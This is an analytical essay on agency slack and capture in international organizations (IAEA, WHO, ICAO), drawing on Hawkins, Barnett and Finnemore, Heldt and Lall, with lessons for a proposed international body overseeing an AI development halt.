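# Agency slack and capture in technical international organizations, and what they imply for a body overseeing an AI halt

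## Delegation to international organizations, and how the IAEA, WHO and ICAO are governed

States delegate much technical work to international organizations. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nuclear material stays out of weapons. The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates the response to epidemics, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets the standards that let an aircraft from one country land safely in another. Each has a permanent staff under a single head and answers to governing bodies of states, which vote on its budget, leadership and decisions. The weakness of this arrangement is that an organization put in charge of a dangerous technology could drift away from what governments wanted, or somebody could take it over.

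The same worry applies to proposals for an AI halt, meaning an enforced stop to AI development beyond a set level of capability or training scale (the amount of computation used to train a model). A promise among governments would probably not hold without verification, because each state would fear that a rival was continuing in secret and would have a motive to do the same. Someone would also have to adjust the limit from time to time, because engineers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, and eventually judge whether it was safe to resume. The draft agreements for a halt give such tasks to an international organization, here called a "halt body". It would have more to decide than an inspectorate that only checks compliance, and if it lifted the halt by mistake or under pressure, there might be no chance to correct the error.

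### Principals, agents and slack

Political scientists took their vocabulary for this problem from economics. In *Delegation under anarchy*, the opening chapter of a 2006 book, Hawkins, Lake and colleagues define delegation as a conditional grant of authority that lets one party act on behalf of another. The principal grants the authority, and the agent receives it. Here the principal is usually the member states acting together, and the agent is the organization's permanent staff (its secretariat) and its head. A principal must be able both to grant the authority and to revoke it. A company or a newspaper can put heavy pressure on a secretariat, but it is not a principal because it cannot revoke the mandate.

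Suppose the owner of an apartment building hires a manager and then moves abroad. If the manager lets boiler inspections lapse because she finds them tedious, she is shirking, or doing too little. If she works hard but spends the roof money on a garden because she likes gardens, that is slippage, or pursuing her own policy instead of the owner's. Both are forms of agency slack, which is action by an agent that the principal does not want. The manager's autonomy is the range of things she could do before the owner sees the accounts and steps in. Autonomy is not bad in itself, since it also lets her call a plumber at midnight without asking. Capture occurs when someone steers the agent away from its mandate and towards a private interest, as when a heating firm takes the manager out to lunch until she gives it every contract. In international organizations, a state, a funder or an industry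 may do the steering.

Capture by a member state is hard to identify because the state is itself part of the principal. A secretariat that does whatever its most powerful member asks may look obedient to that member and disloyal to all the others. Hawkins and colleagues describe some critics who see international organizations as runaway bureaucracies, others who see them as tools of the powerful, and others who think a new master has hijacked them. They attribute the disagreement partly to real differences between organizations, some of which have a lot of autonomy and some very little.

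They also separate autonomy from discretion, which is the leeway a principal grants by setting a goal and leaving the method open. United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit and how to gather evidence. But they had little autonomy, because the United States and other members of the Security Council constantly pressed them for particular results. An agent with a broad mandate can therefore have little freedom in practice.

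Tight control also takes money and effort, which the chapter counts as a loss to principals in addition to whatever the agent does wrong. An owner who flies home every week to check on the manager will suffer very little slack, but she will gain little from having someone else manage the building.

### Why many principals control an agent less well than one

ICAO is like a firm with 193 owners, its member states, who all meet once every three years. Any of them may notice that something is wrong, but none can dismiss the manager alone.

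The first difficulty is that a collective principal has to agree before it can correct its agent. A single employer who dislikes what an employee is doing can change the instructions the same day, but a collective principal has to assemble a majority, and the agent is safe as long as enough members prefer its drift to the remedy. The IAEA's budget, for example, needs two thirds of the votes cast on its 35-member Board of Governors. If all 35 vote, 12 governments that are content with the staff's conduct can block a budget that the other 23 designed to change it.

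Each member state would also rather leave watching the agent to the others, because a government that pays its own experts to check the inspectors' work bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with every other member. A few rich or worried states will therefore probably do most of the watching, and the rest will depend on what those states choose to tell them.

States can't amend a founding treaty as quickly as an employer can rewrite a job description, because each state has to ratify the change separately. In October 2016, ICAO's members signed a protocol to enlarge its Council, the organization's governing board, from 36 states to 40. The protocol needed 128 ratifications, and ICAO announced that the 128th, from Ecuador, arrived on 12 June 2026. Adding four seats took almost ten years, although few states are likely to have strongly opposed the change. An amendment to the IAEA's own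 article on its Board dates from October 1999 and is still not in force.

The apartment building comparison leaves out that member states are often the parties the organization inspects or regulates. A state with something to hide may welcome a lazy inspectorate, whereas ordinary employers seldom have an interest in their own auditor failing.

Hawkins and colleagues, however, conclude that control is not inherently harder to design internationally than domestically, and that the differences are of degree. But in domestic politics the principal is commonly a legislature, which also has many members. The difficulty seems to come much more from the number of principals and how far their preferences diverge than from the fact that they are states. Hawkins and colleagues also expect governments to anticipate this difficulty and, other things being equal, to delegate less when their preferences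 diverge or when an organization's voting rules do not match the real distribution of power.

### The formal structure of the three organizations

The rules below come from the founding treaties: the IAEA Statute, WHO's *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946), and ICAO's Convention on International Civil Aviation (the Chicago Convention). The text used for the Chicago Convention is from PacLII, a Pacific legal database. The founding dates for aviation come from ICAO, and the board sizes are current.

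| | IAEA | WHO | ICAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | Statute signed 26 October 1956, in force 1957 | Constitution signed 22 July 1946, in force 7 April 1948 | Convention signed 7 December 1944; organization began 4 April 1947 |
| Mandate | Spread peaceful nuclear technology and keep it out of military use | The highest possible level of health for all peoples | Safe and orderly growth of civil aviation |
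| Body of all members | General Conference, yearly | World Health Assembly, yearly | Assembly, at least every three years |
| Smaller board | Board of Governors, 35 states | Executive Board, 34 people from 34 elected states | Council, 40 states |
| Head | Director General; the Board appoints and the General Conference approves, for four years | Director-General; the Assembly appoints on the Board's nomination | Secretary General; the Council appoints |
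| Voting | One vote each; simple majority, but two thirds for the budget, amendments and suspensions | One vote each; simple majority, but two thirds for treaties, amendments and other important questions | One vote each; simple majority, but two thirds of the Council for new standards |
| Can compel | Inspection, where a state has accepted it | Regulations, for states that do not opt out | Notice of any departure from a standard; a ban on airlines in breach of a final ruling |
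| Cannot compel | Inspection without a state's agreement | Entry to a country, or acceptance of a treaty | Adoption of a standard |

No state has a veto or extra votes in any of the three, so a state's power depends on whether it gets a seat. At the IAEA, the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member of any region not represented among the ten. The General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms, about half of them each autumn; the IAEA (2025) reported eleven new members in September 2025. Most elected members must step down when their term ends. Designated members serve one-year terms, but the Statute does not stop the Board from choosing them again, so a leading nuclear power can stay more or less permanently. Some members cannot get a seat at all, because a seat requires membership of a regional group. Mayhew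 (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, a negotiating history of the Board, counts 12 states that belong to none.

The Assembly elects the whole ICAO Council every three years, so no state has a designated seat. It is instructed to represent the states of chief importance in air transport, the states that contribute most to air navigation facilities, and every major region. When the Council expanded to 40 members, the four new seats went to Ethiopia and Türkiye with 133 votes each, Oman with 125 and Indonesia with 110, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes* (2026). A big aviation state can lose its seat or never win one. Russia is not on the full list of members published after the vote in *Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye elected to ICAO Council* (Thome, 2026), and the next election is not until 2028.

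WHO's board, by contrast, was evidently meant to consist of experts, though governments choose them. Under WHO's Constitution, the Assembly elects 34 states, at least three from each WHO region, and each is supposed to send a person with technical qualifications in health.

The IAEA has by far the strongest inspection powers. Under its Statute, inspectors have access "at all times to all places and data" and to anyone who works with the relevant material. But the same article limits these rights to projects and arrangements where the parties have asked the agency to apply safeguards, its system of inspections and accounting checks on nuclear material. Most countries make that request because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. If inspectors find a breach, they report it to the Director General, who must pass the report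 to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. It can also cut off the agency's help and ask for materials back. The General Conference may suspend the membership rights of a state that persistently violates the rules, by a two-thirds vote on the Board's recommendation. Only the Security Council, or governments acting on their own, can impose harsher penalties.

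WHO has no inspectors of that kind. It gives technical help when governments request or accept it, and its Assembly can make recommendations on any health matter. The Assembly can also adopt treaties by a two-thirds vote, but a treaty binds only the states that accept it. A state that has not accepted within 18 months must tell WHO why. On five listed subjects, including quarantine and the safety of medicines in international trade, the Assembly can adopt regulations, which bind all members by default, except those that reject them or enter reservations within a fixed period.

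ICAO also treats silence as consent. A new set of standards, known as an annex, needs a two-thirds vote of the Council, which now means 27 states. It then takes effect within about three months unless a majority of all members, 97 of the 193, register their disapproval. Even after a standard takes effect, any state that finds it impracticable to comply, or thinks it necessary to do something different, can depart from it by notifying ICAO of the difference. The Council then tells the other states, and this disclosure is the main sanction.

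The Chicago Convention has tougher enforcement provisions. The Council can rule on a dispute between members over what the Convention means. If it then finds that an airline is defying a final ruling, every member must keep that airline out of its airspace, and the Assembly must suspend the vote of a state in default. ICAO has no aircraft or police, so it relies entirely on other states to enforce the airspace ban. These provisions come closer to forcing a stop than anything else in the three charters. However, the Convention leaves a state free to act as it likes in a war, or in a national emergency that the state itself has declared and reported to the Council.

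Governments can also leave. An IAEA member may withdraw by written notice, and a party to the Chicago Convention may withdraw with one year's notice. WHO's Constitution has no withdrawal clause.

The IAEA must spread nuclear technology as well as guard it, and ICAO must foster air transport as well as make it safe, so both must promote the activity whose dangers they are meant to limit. WHO has no such industry to promote. The drafters of all three charters foresaw some of the risk of capture. They forbade staff to take instructions from outside and committed members not to try to influence the staff. ICAO's charter, the Chicago Convention, also bars anyone with a financial interest in an international airline from representing a state on the Council.

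### Assessed and earmarked contributions

Members pay for these organizations in two main ways, and the difference matters for control. The first is the assessed contribution, a compulsory annual payment that each state owes under an agreed scale. In all three organizations, the full membership decides how to divide the total. The IAEA's scale follows United Nations principles, which are based mainly on capacity to pay, so rich states owe far more than poor ones for the same single vote.

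An earmarked contribution is a voluntary payment that the giver restricts to a chosen purpose. If a government gives WHO $50 million for polio, WHO cannot move the money to malaria, even if most of the Assembly wants it to. In principal-agent terms, members vote collectively on how to spend assessed money, whereas each earmarked gift is a small separate contract between the agent and one giver, who need not be a state.

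The charters differ in how far they allow such contracts. WHO's allows conditional gifts if the Assembly or the Board finds the conditions acceptable and consistent with the organization's policies. The IAEA Statute puts voluntary contributions into a general fund, which the Board spends with the General Conference's approval, so on paper the members decide how the money is used. The finance chapter of the Chicago Convention covers only assessed contributions.

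Assessed contributions are compulsory, but none of these organizations can seize a debtor's assets to collect them. An IAEA member loses its vote once its arrears reach two years' worth of contributions, unless the General Conference decides that the failure to pay was beyond the member's control. At WHO and ICAO, the members may choose to suspend a debtor's vote, and WHO can also withhold services. A donor that declines to renew an earmarked gift breaks no rule and keeps its vote.

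## The case that the main danger is an organization its members cannot control

Some critics think the members of the IAEA, WHO and ICAO have mostly nominal control over these organizations, even though they formally control the budget, the rules and the top appointments. They argue that once a secretariat has a mandate, money and experts, it will follow its own aims and governments will struggle to stop it. Hawkins and colleagues, who do not share this view in its extreme form, describe it as a fear of "institutional Frankensteins" that have escaped their makers' control.

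The argument holds even if nobody in the secretariat is corrupt or hungry for power. It requires only that staff want something slightly different from what the governments want, and that the governments find it hard to notice the difference or to agree on a response. Both conditions are common, and Hawkins and colleagues regard some autonomy as an unavoidable by-product of imperfect control.

### Why a secretariat would want something different

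A lawyer's interests can differ from a client's because she has a career and an income apart from that client. It is harder to see why an international organization would have separate interests, because states usually create it and write its mission. Barnett and Finnemore (1999), in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, point out that principal-agent theory doesn't explain why such an agent would want anything its creators do not. Students of American government filled this gap by assuming that bureaucrats want larger budgets and more territory. That assumption is incomplete, since many officials of the military alliance NATO opposed its expansion in the 1990s.

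Following the sociologist Max Weber, Barnett and Finnemore argue that officials have power partly because people accept impersonal rules as legitimate, and partly because officials know things that politicians do not. The World Bank had far more influence on development policy than its share of aid money would suggest, because it employed so many of the experts. The UN refugee agency made life-and-death decisions about refugees without consulting them. In both cases, the staff's reputation for neutral expertise gave them authority that did not come from any government.

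The habits that make a bureaucracy useful can also turn it against its own mission, a failure Barnett and Finnemore call pathology. Routines let a large staff do complicated work predictably, but people can come to follow a routine for its own sake. Specialists know a great deal about one thing, but a department full of them tends to develop its own idea of what matters. Two of Barnett and Finnemore's five mechanisms seem especially worrying for an inspectorate. One is the "normalization of deviance", in which staff come to see small departures from a rule as normal. The other is insulation, in which staff hear so little from outside that they do not learn they are failing. The threat of a budget cut may deter an official knowingly ignoring instructions, but it will do little about a failure that nobody on the staff has noticed.

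Professional training matters a lot in WHO's case. In *Synthesizing Rationalist and Constructivist Approaches to International Organizations*, Cortell and Peterson compare WHO with the World Trade Organization, and expect career professionals to develop shared preferences of their own more readily than officials on loan from governments. WHO's staff are largely doctors and other health specialists. But they know that governments pay for the organization, and this has often made them cautious. In 1989 the Palestine Liberation Organization applied to join WHO, and the United States threatened to withhold its contribution, a quarter of the budget, if the application succeeded. The secretariat then restrained many, if not all, of its members. The Director-General, Hiroshi Nakajima, lobbied the members to put the organization's survival first and brokered a compromise.

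### How far an agent can drift

The rule for overruling the agent matters a great deal, as a small example shows. Suppose three states set up an inspectorate whose strictness can range from 0 to 10. State A wants 2, B wants 5 and C wants 8, while the inspectors want 9. Each state dislikes a level in proportion to its distance from the one that state wants. The inspectors choose a level, and the states can replace it if enough of them agree on another.

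If overruling the inspectors takes unanimity, they can't keep 9, because all three states would prefer 8. But they can keep 8, because it is exactly what C wants, and C will refuse any change however much A and B complain.

Under majority rule, if acting has no downside for the states, the inspectors lose all their influence. At any level above 5, A and B will both vote to come down to 5. Only A then wants to go lower and only C wants to go higher, so neither move has a majority, and the level stays at 5, where B, the middle state, wants it.

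Now suppose that each state loses one unit, in expert time and diplomatic quarrels, when the inspectors are overruled. At 6, B would gain one unit by returning to 5 but lose one unit in the process, so B doesn't bother, and A cannot act alone. At 6.5, B would gain 1.5 units, which is more than it would lose. The inspectors can therefore hold 6. Under unanimity, the same loss would let them keep the 9 they wanted, since C would gain only one unit from a return to 8.

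| Rule for overruling the inspectors | Cost to each state | Strictest level they can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 0 | 8 |
| Unanimity | 1 | 9 |
| Majority | 0 | 5 |
| Majority | 1 | 6 |

If the states had wanted levels of 4, 5 and 6, inspectors under a unanimity rule could have held the level no higher than 6, assuming that objecting took no effort. Much of the inspectors' freedom to depart from what the members want therefore comes from disagreement among the members, and a demanding voting rule adds to it. Secrecy makes objecting harder, because states must first find out what the inspectors are doing. Inspectors can also use this freedom to do too little. With the states' original preferences and the same rule, lazy inspectors who wanted a level of 1 could hold it at 2.

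At 8, the inspectors are three units away from what a majority would choose, but C has no reason to complain. Whether this counts as slack depends on whose wishes are treated as the principal's.

The WTO's Appellate Body, a panel of seven that hears appeals in trade disputes, was very close to the unanimity case. Its rulings took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject them. In a 1997 dispute over bananas, it let St Lucia use private lawyers, which no country had done in fifty years of trade proceedings. The United States disliked this decision but could not overturn it while St Lucia supported it. The Appellate Body later allowed briefs from non-governmental organizations, although most governments had opposed them when they negotiated the treaty.

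Cortell and Peterson generalize from such cases that staff have the most freedom where they can act without prior approval and where many states must agree to reverse them. If a few states hold the votes, staff will find those states harder to defy but easier to lobby, because there are fewer governments to persuade.

### What governments can do about it

Governments have several ways to control an agent, but each is either burdensome or only partly effective. One is to write precise rules, which narrow the agent's discretion but go out of date. Before 2005, the international health regulations required governments to tell WHO about outbreaks of only three diseases, cholera, plague and yellow fever, so they did not cover AIDS when it appeared. A fixed limit on training computation would go out of date in the same way.

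Political scientists distinguish two forms of monitoring, police patrols and fire alarms. In a police patrol, the principals check the agent's work themselves, through regular reports and committee hearings. This takes time, and governments may lack the expertise to judge what they see. With a fire alarm, they wait for somebody else, such as an interest group or a court, to complain. This takes less effort, but it requires outsiders who can see the problem. Few outsiders can do so in nuclear inspections, because most of the evidence is confidential.

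Governments can also screen the people who do the work. WTO members choose the pool of dispute panelists, and a state can reject a panelist in its own case. Lending officials to a secretariat gives governments even more control and so reduces slack, but it makes capture easier because each official is likely to be loyal to one government rather than to the whole membership.

Governments can also set one agent to check another. The UN's Joint Inspection Unit, for example, is an independent office that evaluates 28 UN bodies. But an auditor is also an agent with its own limits and interests, and governments must still act on what it finds.

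Members are left with sanctions. They can cut a budget, refuse to reappoint staff, narrow a mandate or take the work elsewhere. They usually have to agree first, unless the rules let one state act alone, as they did at the WTO. Consensus had protected the Appellate Body's rulings, but appointments needed it too, so several American administrations that complained of judicial overreach were able to block new judges. Since December 2019 the body has had too few judges to hear appeals from any member.

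More control does not reliably reduce slack. Jankauskas, Knill and Bayerlein (2024) argue in *More control–less agency slack?* that agents differ in how hard they try to get around their principals. *More Control*, an earlier conference version by Jankauskas, Bayerlein and Knill, compared eight organizations. The International Labour Organization and the UN refugee agency fitted the usual theory. But NATO's staff did not slack even though its members controlled them loosely, and the International Monetary Fund showed a high risk of slack despite tight control. The researchers suggest mutual trust and shared perceptions of outside threats as possible reasons.

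### Slack in sixteen UN institutions

Most of the evidence on organizations that escape their members' control comes from single cases, which scholars may have picked because something went wrong. *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?* (Heldt, Mello and colleagues, 2022) instead compares sixteen UN institutions, including the IAEA, WHO and ICAO. It counts the World Tourism Organization twice, before and after a reorganization, for a total of seventeen cases.

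Slack is hard to observe, so the researchers looked for four reactions by the members: hiring an outside evaluator, setting up a monitoring committee, cutting the budget and cutting staff. A case scored 1 if it had at least three of these reactions, 0.7 if it had two, 0.3 if it had one and 0 if it had none. The source documents were 23 management reports by the Joint Inspection Unit, and reactions that the reports stressed were given extra weight.

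The researchers also scored each institution on four features that they expected to encourage slack:

- staffing rules that favor the secretariat over governments
- wide access for outsiders, such as companies and campaign groups
- extensive delegation inside the organization, which lets the head blame subordinates
- a vague mandate

The study uses qualitative comparative analysis, which suits a sample too small for ordinary statistics. The method groups cases by their combination of features and identifies which combinations are consistently associated with slack, rather than estimating a separate effect for each feature. Four features, each present or absent, make 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations. Slack was consistent in all four combinations that had both secretariat-friendly staffing and wide outside access, whether or not the mandate was vague or the internal delegation extensive. The method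 therefore drops mandate and delegation from the result, leaving only staffing and access.

Heldt and colleagues found two paths to slack. One combines favorable staffing with wide access, and WHO is an example. The other combines favorable staffing with extensive internal delegation and a vague mandate. Together the paths account for nine of the eleven cases of slack. Favorable staffing is common to both and comes close to being a necessary condition.

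WHO scored 0.7 for slack, the IAEA 0.3 and ICAO 0. ICAO's member states controlled it so closely that its Council took part in daily management and in appointing professional staff. The IAEA's staffing rules favored governments, and its Director General and senior staff kept tight central control. The IAEA, which had the strongest inspection powers, therefore showed little slack, and this counts against the view that strong powers are what make an agent dangerous.

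As Heldt and colleagues acknowledge, though, the measure has a serious weakness because it detects slack only after the members have punished it. In the three-state example, inspectors who held 8 under unanimity would provoke no collective reaction and so would probably score zero. The study may therefore miss slack where members have lost control.

The scoring may also indicate slack where there was none. The evidence against the UN's trade and development body (UNCTAD) includes a fall in voluntary contributions from $36.8 million in 2007 to $30.7 million in 2010, but the financial crisis happened in those years and may have caused the fall. WHO's score, by contrast, includes no budget cut, although according to the same article members froze WHO's regular budget in the 1990s and major donors reduced their funding.

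With so few cases, one or two different scores could change the result. Six of the sixteen combinations had no case, and only UNCTAD and the World Intellectual Property Organization fit the second path without fitting the first. The UN's drugs and crime office showed slack even though its donors controlled staffing. The Food and Agriculture Organization had staffing that favored the secretariat but little slack, perhaps because it relied heavily on short contracts. The inspectors' reports supplied both the features and much of the evidence of slack, so a generally damning report could have raised both scores. The finding on staffing is plausible and fits earlier work, but it is an association in a small sample.

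### WHO in the 1990s

In *Regaining control of errant agents?*, Heldt (2017) asked what governments can do once slack has happened. During the 1980s, WHO's secretariat promoted programs that developing countries wanted. Other members, above all the United States, objected, and critics accused the secretariat of irresponsible budget growth and incompetent management.

WHO's members tried many ways to control it. They held down the regular budget and put more of their money into earmarked funds. The United States turned to the World Bank, giving it more for health promotion than WHO's entire annual budget. WHO's permanent staff fell from 4,693 in 1991 to 3,846 in 1998. The Joint Inspection Unit examined WHO repeatedly and concluded in 2001 that WHO's impact on members' health systems was "very limited". The secretariat agreed to carry out only about a third of the inspectors' suggestions.

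Members also relied on internal auditors, an external auditor and, from 2009, a committee of independent experts. The internal oversight office had only one full-time evaluator, and the inspectors recommended giving it more staff, so an attempt to control the secretariat led to a recommendation to enlarge it. The chief internal auditor reported to the Director-General, who ran the organization being audited.

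WHO's structure made it harder for its members to control. It had six regional offices and 154 country offices, and the governments of each region chose their own regional director, so the full membership could not credibly threaten to dismiss one. The African regional office refused the external auditor's request for information. She resigned, saying she could no longer guarantee that the audit system worked.

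According to Heldt, the members regained only partial control. Earmarking gave donors influence because they could stop funding programs that disappointed them. But budget and staff cuts did not reverse the agency slack, since WHO found other sources of money, and by about 2015 its permanent staff had grown to 6,233.

Heldt contrasts this with the European Commission in 2015, when its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, opened talks with Greece on bridge financing against the wishes of eurozone governments. Finance ministers already received regular reports from the Commission through their own committees. They threatened to strip it of powers and soon regained control. Heldt attributes this to central monitoring, a unified organization and credible sanctions. The two bodies differed in all three respects, and in many others, so we can't tell from the comparison which differences explain the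 outcomes.

The WHO case is also doubtful as an example of slack. Cortell and Peterson note that developing countries had held a two-thirds majority in the Assembly since the 1960s. A secretariat that backed their programs was following most of its members, though it displeased those who paid most of the budget. In the earlier example's terms, the agent had settled near the majority's preferred level, and state C was calling it a runaway. The dispute was at least as much among the members as between them and their staff. This fits the argument in *Beyond institutional design* (Lall 2017) that states with narrow national aims obstruct these organizations more than wayward officials do.

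### SARS and the 2005 health regulations

WHO's response to SARS is a much clearer case of staff exceeding their authority. Under the old health regulations, WHO had no legal right to publish information about an outbreak unless it came from a government's official report. Director-General Marcolino Candau broke this rule in 1970 by announcing a cholera outbreak in Guinea after the government ignored repeated appeals to report it. There was little fallout, but the staff did not do this again for decades. In 1997 they began using a network that searched unofficial sources for signs of outbreaks, and the Assembly formally approved the practice only in 2001.

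SARS, a new and sometimes fatal respiratory disease, came to WHO's attention in February 2003. It was not one of the three listed diseases, so China had no duty to report it. WHO officials nevertheless publicly accused the Chinese government of keeping WHO staff out of Guangdong province, where the epidemic might have begun. On 12 March WHO issued a global alert. Over the following weeks it warned travelers to avoid Hong Kong, Toronto, Taiwan and parts of China, and set conditions for lifting the warnings. China and Canada complained about the harm to trade and tourism. The legal scholar David Fidler, whom Cortell and Peterson quote, judged that WHO had exceeded even the powers it was then requesting. Its draft of new regulations provided for recommendations to governments, but WHO had issued these warnings directly to the public.

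Some staff had objected, fearing that WHO would lose credibility if the warnings proved excessive. Most thought their duty as health professionals required them to speak. They could do so because publishing a warning needed nobody's approval and the members had no procedure for overturning one. In this case, the dispersed control that critics worry about let WHO act within weeks.

In late May 2003 the Assembly unanimously asked the Director-General to take unofficial reports into account in future and, after informing the government concerned, to alert the world to serious threats. SARS is hard to classify because China and Canada saw the warnings as slack in April, but the membership as a whole apparently did not in May. The measure that Heldt and colleagues used would also not detect the warnings, because the members responded by widening the mandate and did not impose any of the four punishments.

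Slack is therefore not always harmful, as Heldt and colleagues acknowledge, citing the European Central Bank's improvisation during the euro crisis. An agent that knows more than its principals can sometimes serve their purpose better by departing from their instructions. But the praise for WHO came after the epidemic had receded. If the warnings had been a mistake, the same freedom would have made the mistake harder to correct, and the cities WHO named would have suffered for it.

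The danger also depends on whether the agent's action can be reversed or ignored. WHO published advice, which it could withdraw and which governments and travelers could ignore. The same would be true of an alarm that a halt body raised without authority, but not of a decision to let a dangerous training run proceed.

WHO's conduct in 2003 was also unusual. In *Dutiful agents, rogue actors, or both?*, Cortell and Peterson (2006) conclude that even agents that can slack usually do what their principals intend, and that WHO's staff stayed within their mandate for most of the organization's history, both before and after SARS.

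Governments then wrote much of what the staff had done into law. The revised International Health Regulations, which the Assembly adopted in May 2005, no longer relied on a short list of diseases. A state must now notify WHO of any event that may amount to an international health emergency, within 24 hours of assessing it. WHO may use unofficial reports, but before acting on them it must consult the government concerned and try to get them verified. The Director-General decides whether an emergency exists after hearing from that government and a committee of experts, and the government cannot veto the decision. The staff had been lobbying for a revision since 1995, so SARS probably sped up a change already under way. The members did keep some control, because WHO's emergency recommendations are not binding and a government can still keep WHO's experts out.

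## The case that the main danger is capture by powerful member states

When a government keeps WHO's experts away from an outbreak, a member state is obstructing WHO's work, not the staff. The political scientist Ranjit Lall argued that this is the usual pattern in a 2017 article and developed the argument in his 2023 book, *Making International Institutions Work*. If he is right, tighter control by governments will often make an organization worse at its job.

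### Why states would spoil what they created

Lall argues that governments come to undermine organizations they set up and pay for because their interests change once the organizations exist. He compares these governments to Jekyll and Hyde.

Suppose ten states are designing an inspectorate and must decide whether it may ever exempt a laboratory. An exemption is worth 5 units to the state that gets it and harms each of the other nine by 1 unit. None of them knows yet which state will want one, so each expects an average of (5 − 9)/10 = −0.4 units from an exemption, and all ten agree to ban them. Years later, one state has a laboratory it would rather not open to inspectors. It now expects to gain 5 units from an exemption, so it has a reason to pressure the inspectors, even if it sincerely supported the ban.

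Economists call this time inconsistency. Governments that expect to be tempted into inflation can hand monetary policy to a central bank whose independence the law protects. Lall thinks this remedy is much weaker internationally, because no authority above the states can enforce the rules that divide work between governments and staff. Other members could protest, but each would rather leave that to the rest. The rules' drafters also cannot foresee which national interests the organization will threaten. Since changing the rules usually takes a large majority, a state that finds a rule inconvenient is likely to bypass it.

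Lall thinks officials have less reason to work against the mission. Those who want bigger budgets or more influence will get them more easily if governments think the organization does well, and many officials took the job because they believe in its goals. This is a fair reply to the idea that officials are empire-builders, but a weaker reply to Barnett and Finnemore, because staff who believe in their mission can still come to treat small departures from a rule as normal.

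### Autonomy on paper and in practice

Lall used ratings that the governments of Australia, Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden published between 2008 and 2013, covering 53 organizations in total. The British and Australian ratings each cover 41 organizations and score them on criteria including results, cost control, financial management and openness. Lall combined each government's scores into an index, then put the five indexes on a common scale and averaged them.

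To measure autonomy, he surveyed the heads of all 53 organizations. He asked whether the permanent staff propose policies, draft the budget and prepare the governing bodies' agenda, and whether those bodies usually decide by majority vote or need unanimity. He took two more items from the accounts, the share of contributions from non-state donors and the share of income the organization earned itself. Each of the six items counts for up to one point, so this index of de facto autonomy, or autonomy in practice, runs from 0 to 6. He then scored the same six items from charters and rules of procedure to measure de jure autonomy, or autonomy on paper.

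The two scores differ, even after rounding, in almost four fifths of the organizations. The correlation between them is 0.35, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. Lall reports that this correlation is not statistically significant, but with 53 cases a correlation of that size ordinarily would be, so formal rules may matter somewhat more than he allows.

He then used regression to estimate how ratings vary with autonomy, controlling for the organizations' age, staff size, and presence of field offices.

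| | Autonomy on paper | Autonomy in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Change in average rating (0 to 100) for one more point of autonomy | 1.8, not distinguishable from zero | 11.1 |
| Share of the variation in ratings that the model explains | 3% | 22% |

One point is about one standard deviation, so the effect is substantial, though the margin of error runs from roughly 5 to 17. Autonomy in practice also predicted the ratings given by each of the five governments separately, except Denmark, which rated only 17 organizations.

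Two food agencies in Rome show how practice can differ from the rules. Under the constitution of the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the director-general drafts the program of work and members decide most questions by majority. In practice, committees of government delegates write the program, and the governing bodies nearly always decide by consensus, which gives every state a veto. One senior official told Lall that "the rules say one thing, but member states do something else". In 1946 the big food exporters, led by the United States, vetoed a plan for a world food reserve, and in 1954 they secured guidelines to stop food aid from displacing their exports.

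At the World Food Programme (WFP), by contrast, the staff do prepare the plans and budget, and the board often votes on sensitive matters. During the Cold War the staff pushed through projects in Cuba, Vietnam and other Soviet allies despite informal American opposition. In most of these cases the United States expected to lose a vote, so it did not block consensus. The WFP has spent about 7 percent of its budget on administration and FAO about a fifth, but these figures are not closely comparable because the WFP ships food in bulk and FAO mostly collects data and gives advice.

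Even an organization's formal autonomy takes judgment to score. In the article, Lall describes the WFP's rules as giving its staff extensive autonomy, but in the book he says the WFP had to overcome stringent formal constraints.

### Where autonomy in practice comes from

Lall traces autonomy in practice to two sources. One is alliances with outside partners that share in the organization's work, such as charities, companies and other international bodies. A charity that distributes the WFP's food has a stake in its success. If a government interferes, the charity can lobby that government at home and publicize the harm. Partners also supply information that helps staff draft proposals and money that makes budget threats less effective. The WFP had about 1,250 non-governmental partners, and according to one of its officials, pressure from CARE and Save the Children helped persuade the United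 States to stop opposing food purchases in or near the countries in need. Most of FAO's partnerships were symbolic, and Lall expects symbolic partners to do little because they have nothing to lose.

The other source is work that governments find hard to monitor. In the article, Lall measured this by how technical the work was, and organizations whose staff did their own research scored about 0.7 points higher on autonomy in practice. The book focuses more on tasks. Governments can easily follow negotiations that an organization hosts, because their delegates are in the room, but they find it much harder to follow emergency field operations, the selection of projects to fund, or the design of loan conditions. A government that doesn't know how a proposal will affect its interests cannot easily oppose it or write a better one.

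Lall classes checking compliance as a task that states can easily watch, which suggests that an inspectorate would have little natural protection from capture. His reason is that most organizations cannot observe compliance directly and have to ask states for reports. The IAEA, however, sends inspectors to sites and handles confidential evidence. A halt body with its own inspectors would probably do the same, which would make it harder for states to watch than Lall's category implies.

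In any case, an institution's task does not determine how it ranks. The World Trade Organization mainly hosts negotiations and calls itself member-driven, yet it ranks 14th of the 54 institutions in the book. UNCTAD, which Lall puts in the same category, ranks last.

### How well the argument stands up

Governments might give more freedom to organizations that have already done well, in which case performance would cause autonomy. Lall tested for this with an instrumental variable, a third factor that should affect performance only through autonomy. He used the technical complexity of the organizations' work, and still found a positive relation between autonomy and performance. But expert staff may do better work whether or not governments leave them alone, and Lall acknowledges that the data cannot rule this out.

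In his book, Lall accepts that autonomy and good results each help produce the other. Good results discourage states from interfering, because a state that damages a respected organization loses more of what the organization provides and looks worse for doing so. But he argues that changes in autonomy come first. States will reward autonomy only if they think it produced the good results, and a lucky improvement would not persuade them of that.

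The ratings may also be skewed because rich donors favor organizations that do what they want. Lall responds by showing that the five sets of ratings tend to agree with one another and with surveys that include people in developing countries. But the governments had used those surveys as evidence for their ratings, so some of the agreement is to be expected.

Lall's better defense is that this bias should work against his finding. A donor that valued obedience would rate the organizations it controlled highest, but the highest ratings went to those where states had the least control. However, developing countries hold the majority in many UN bodies, and donors may prefer organizations that this majority cannot direct.

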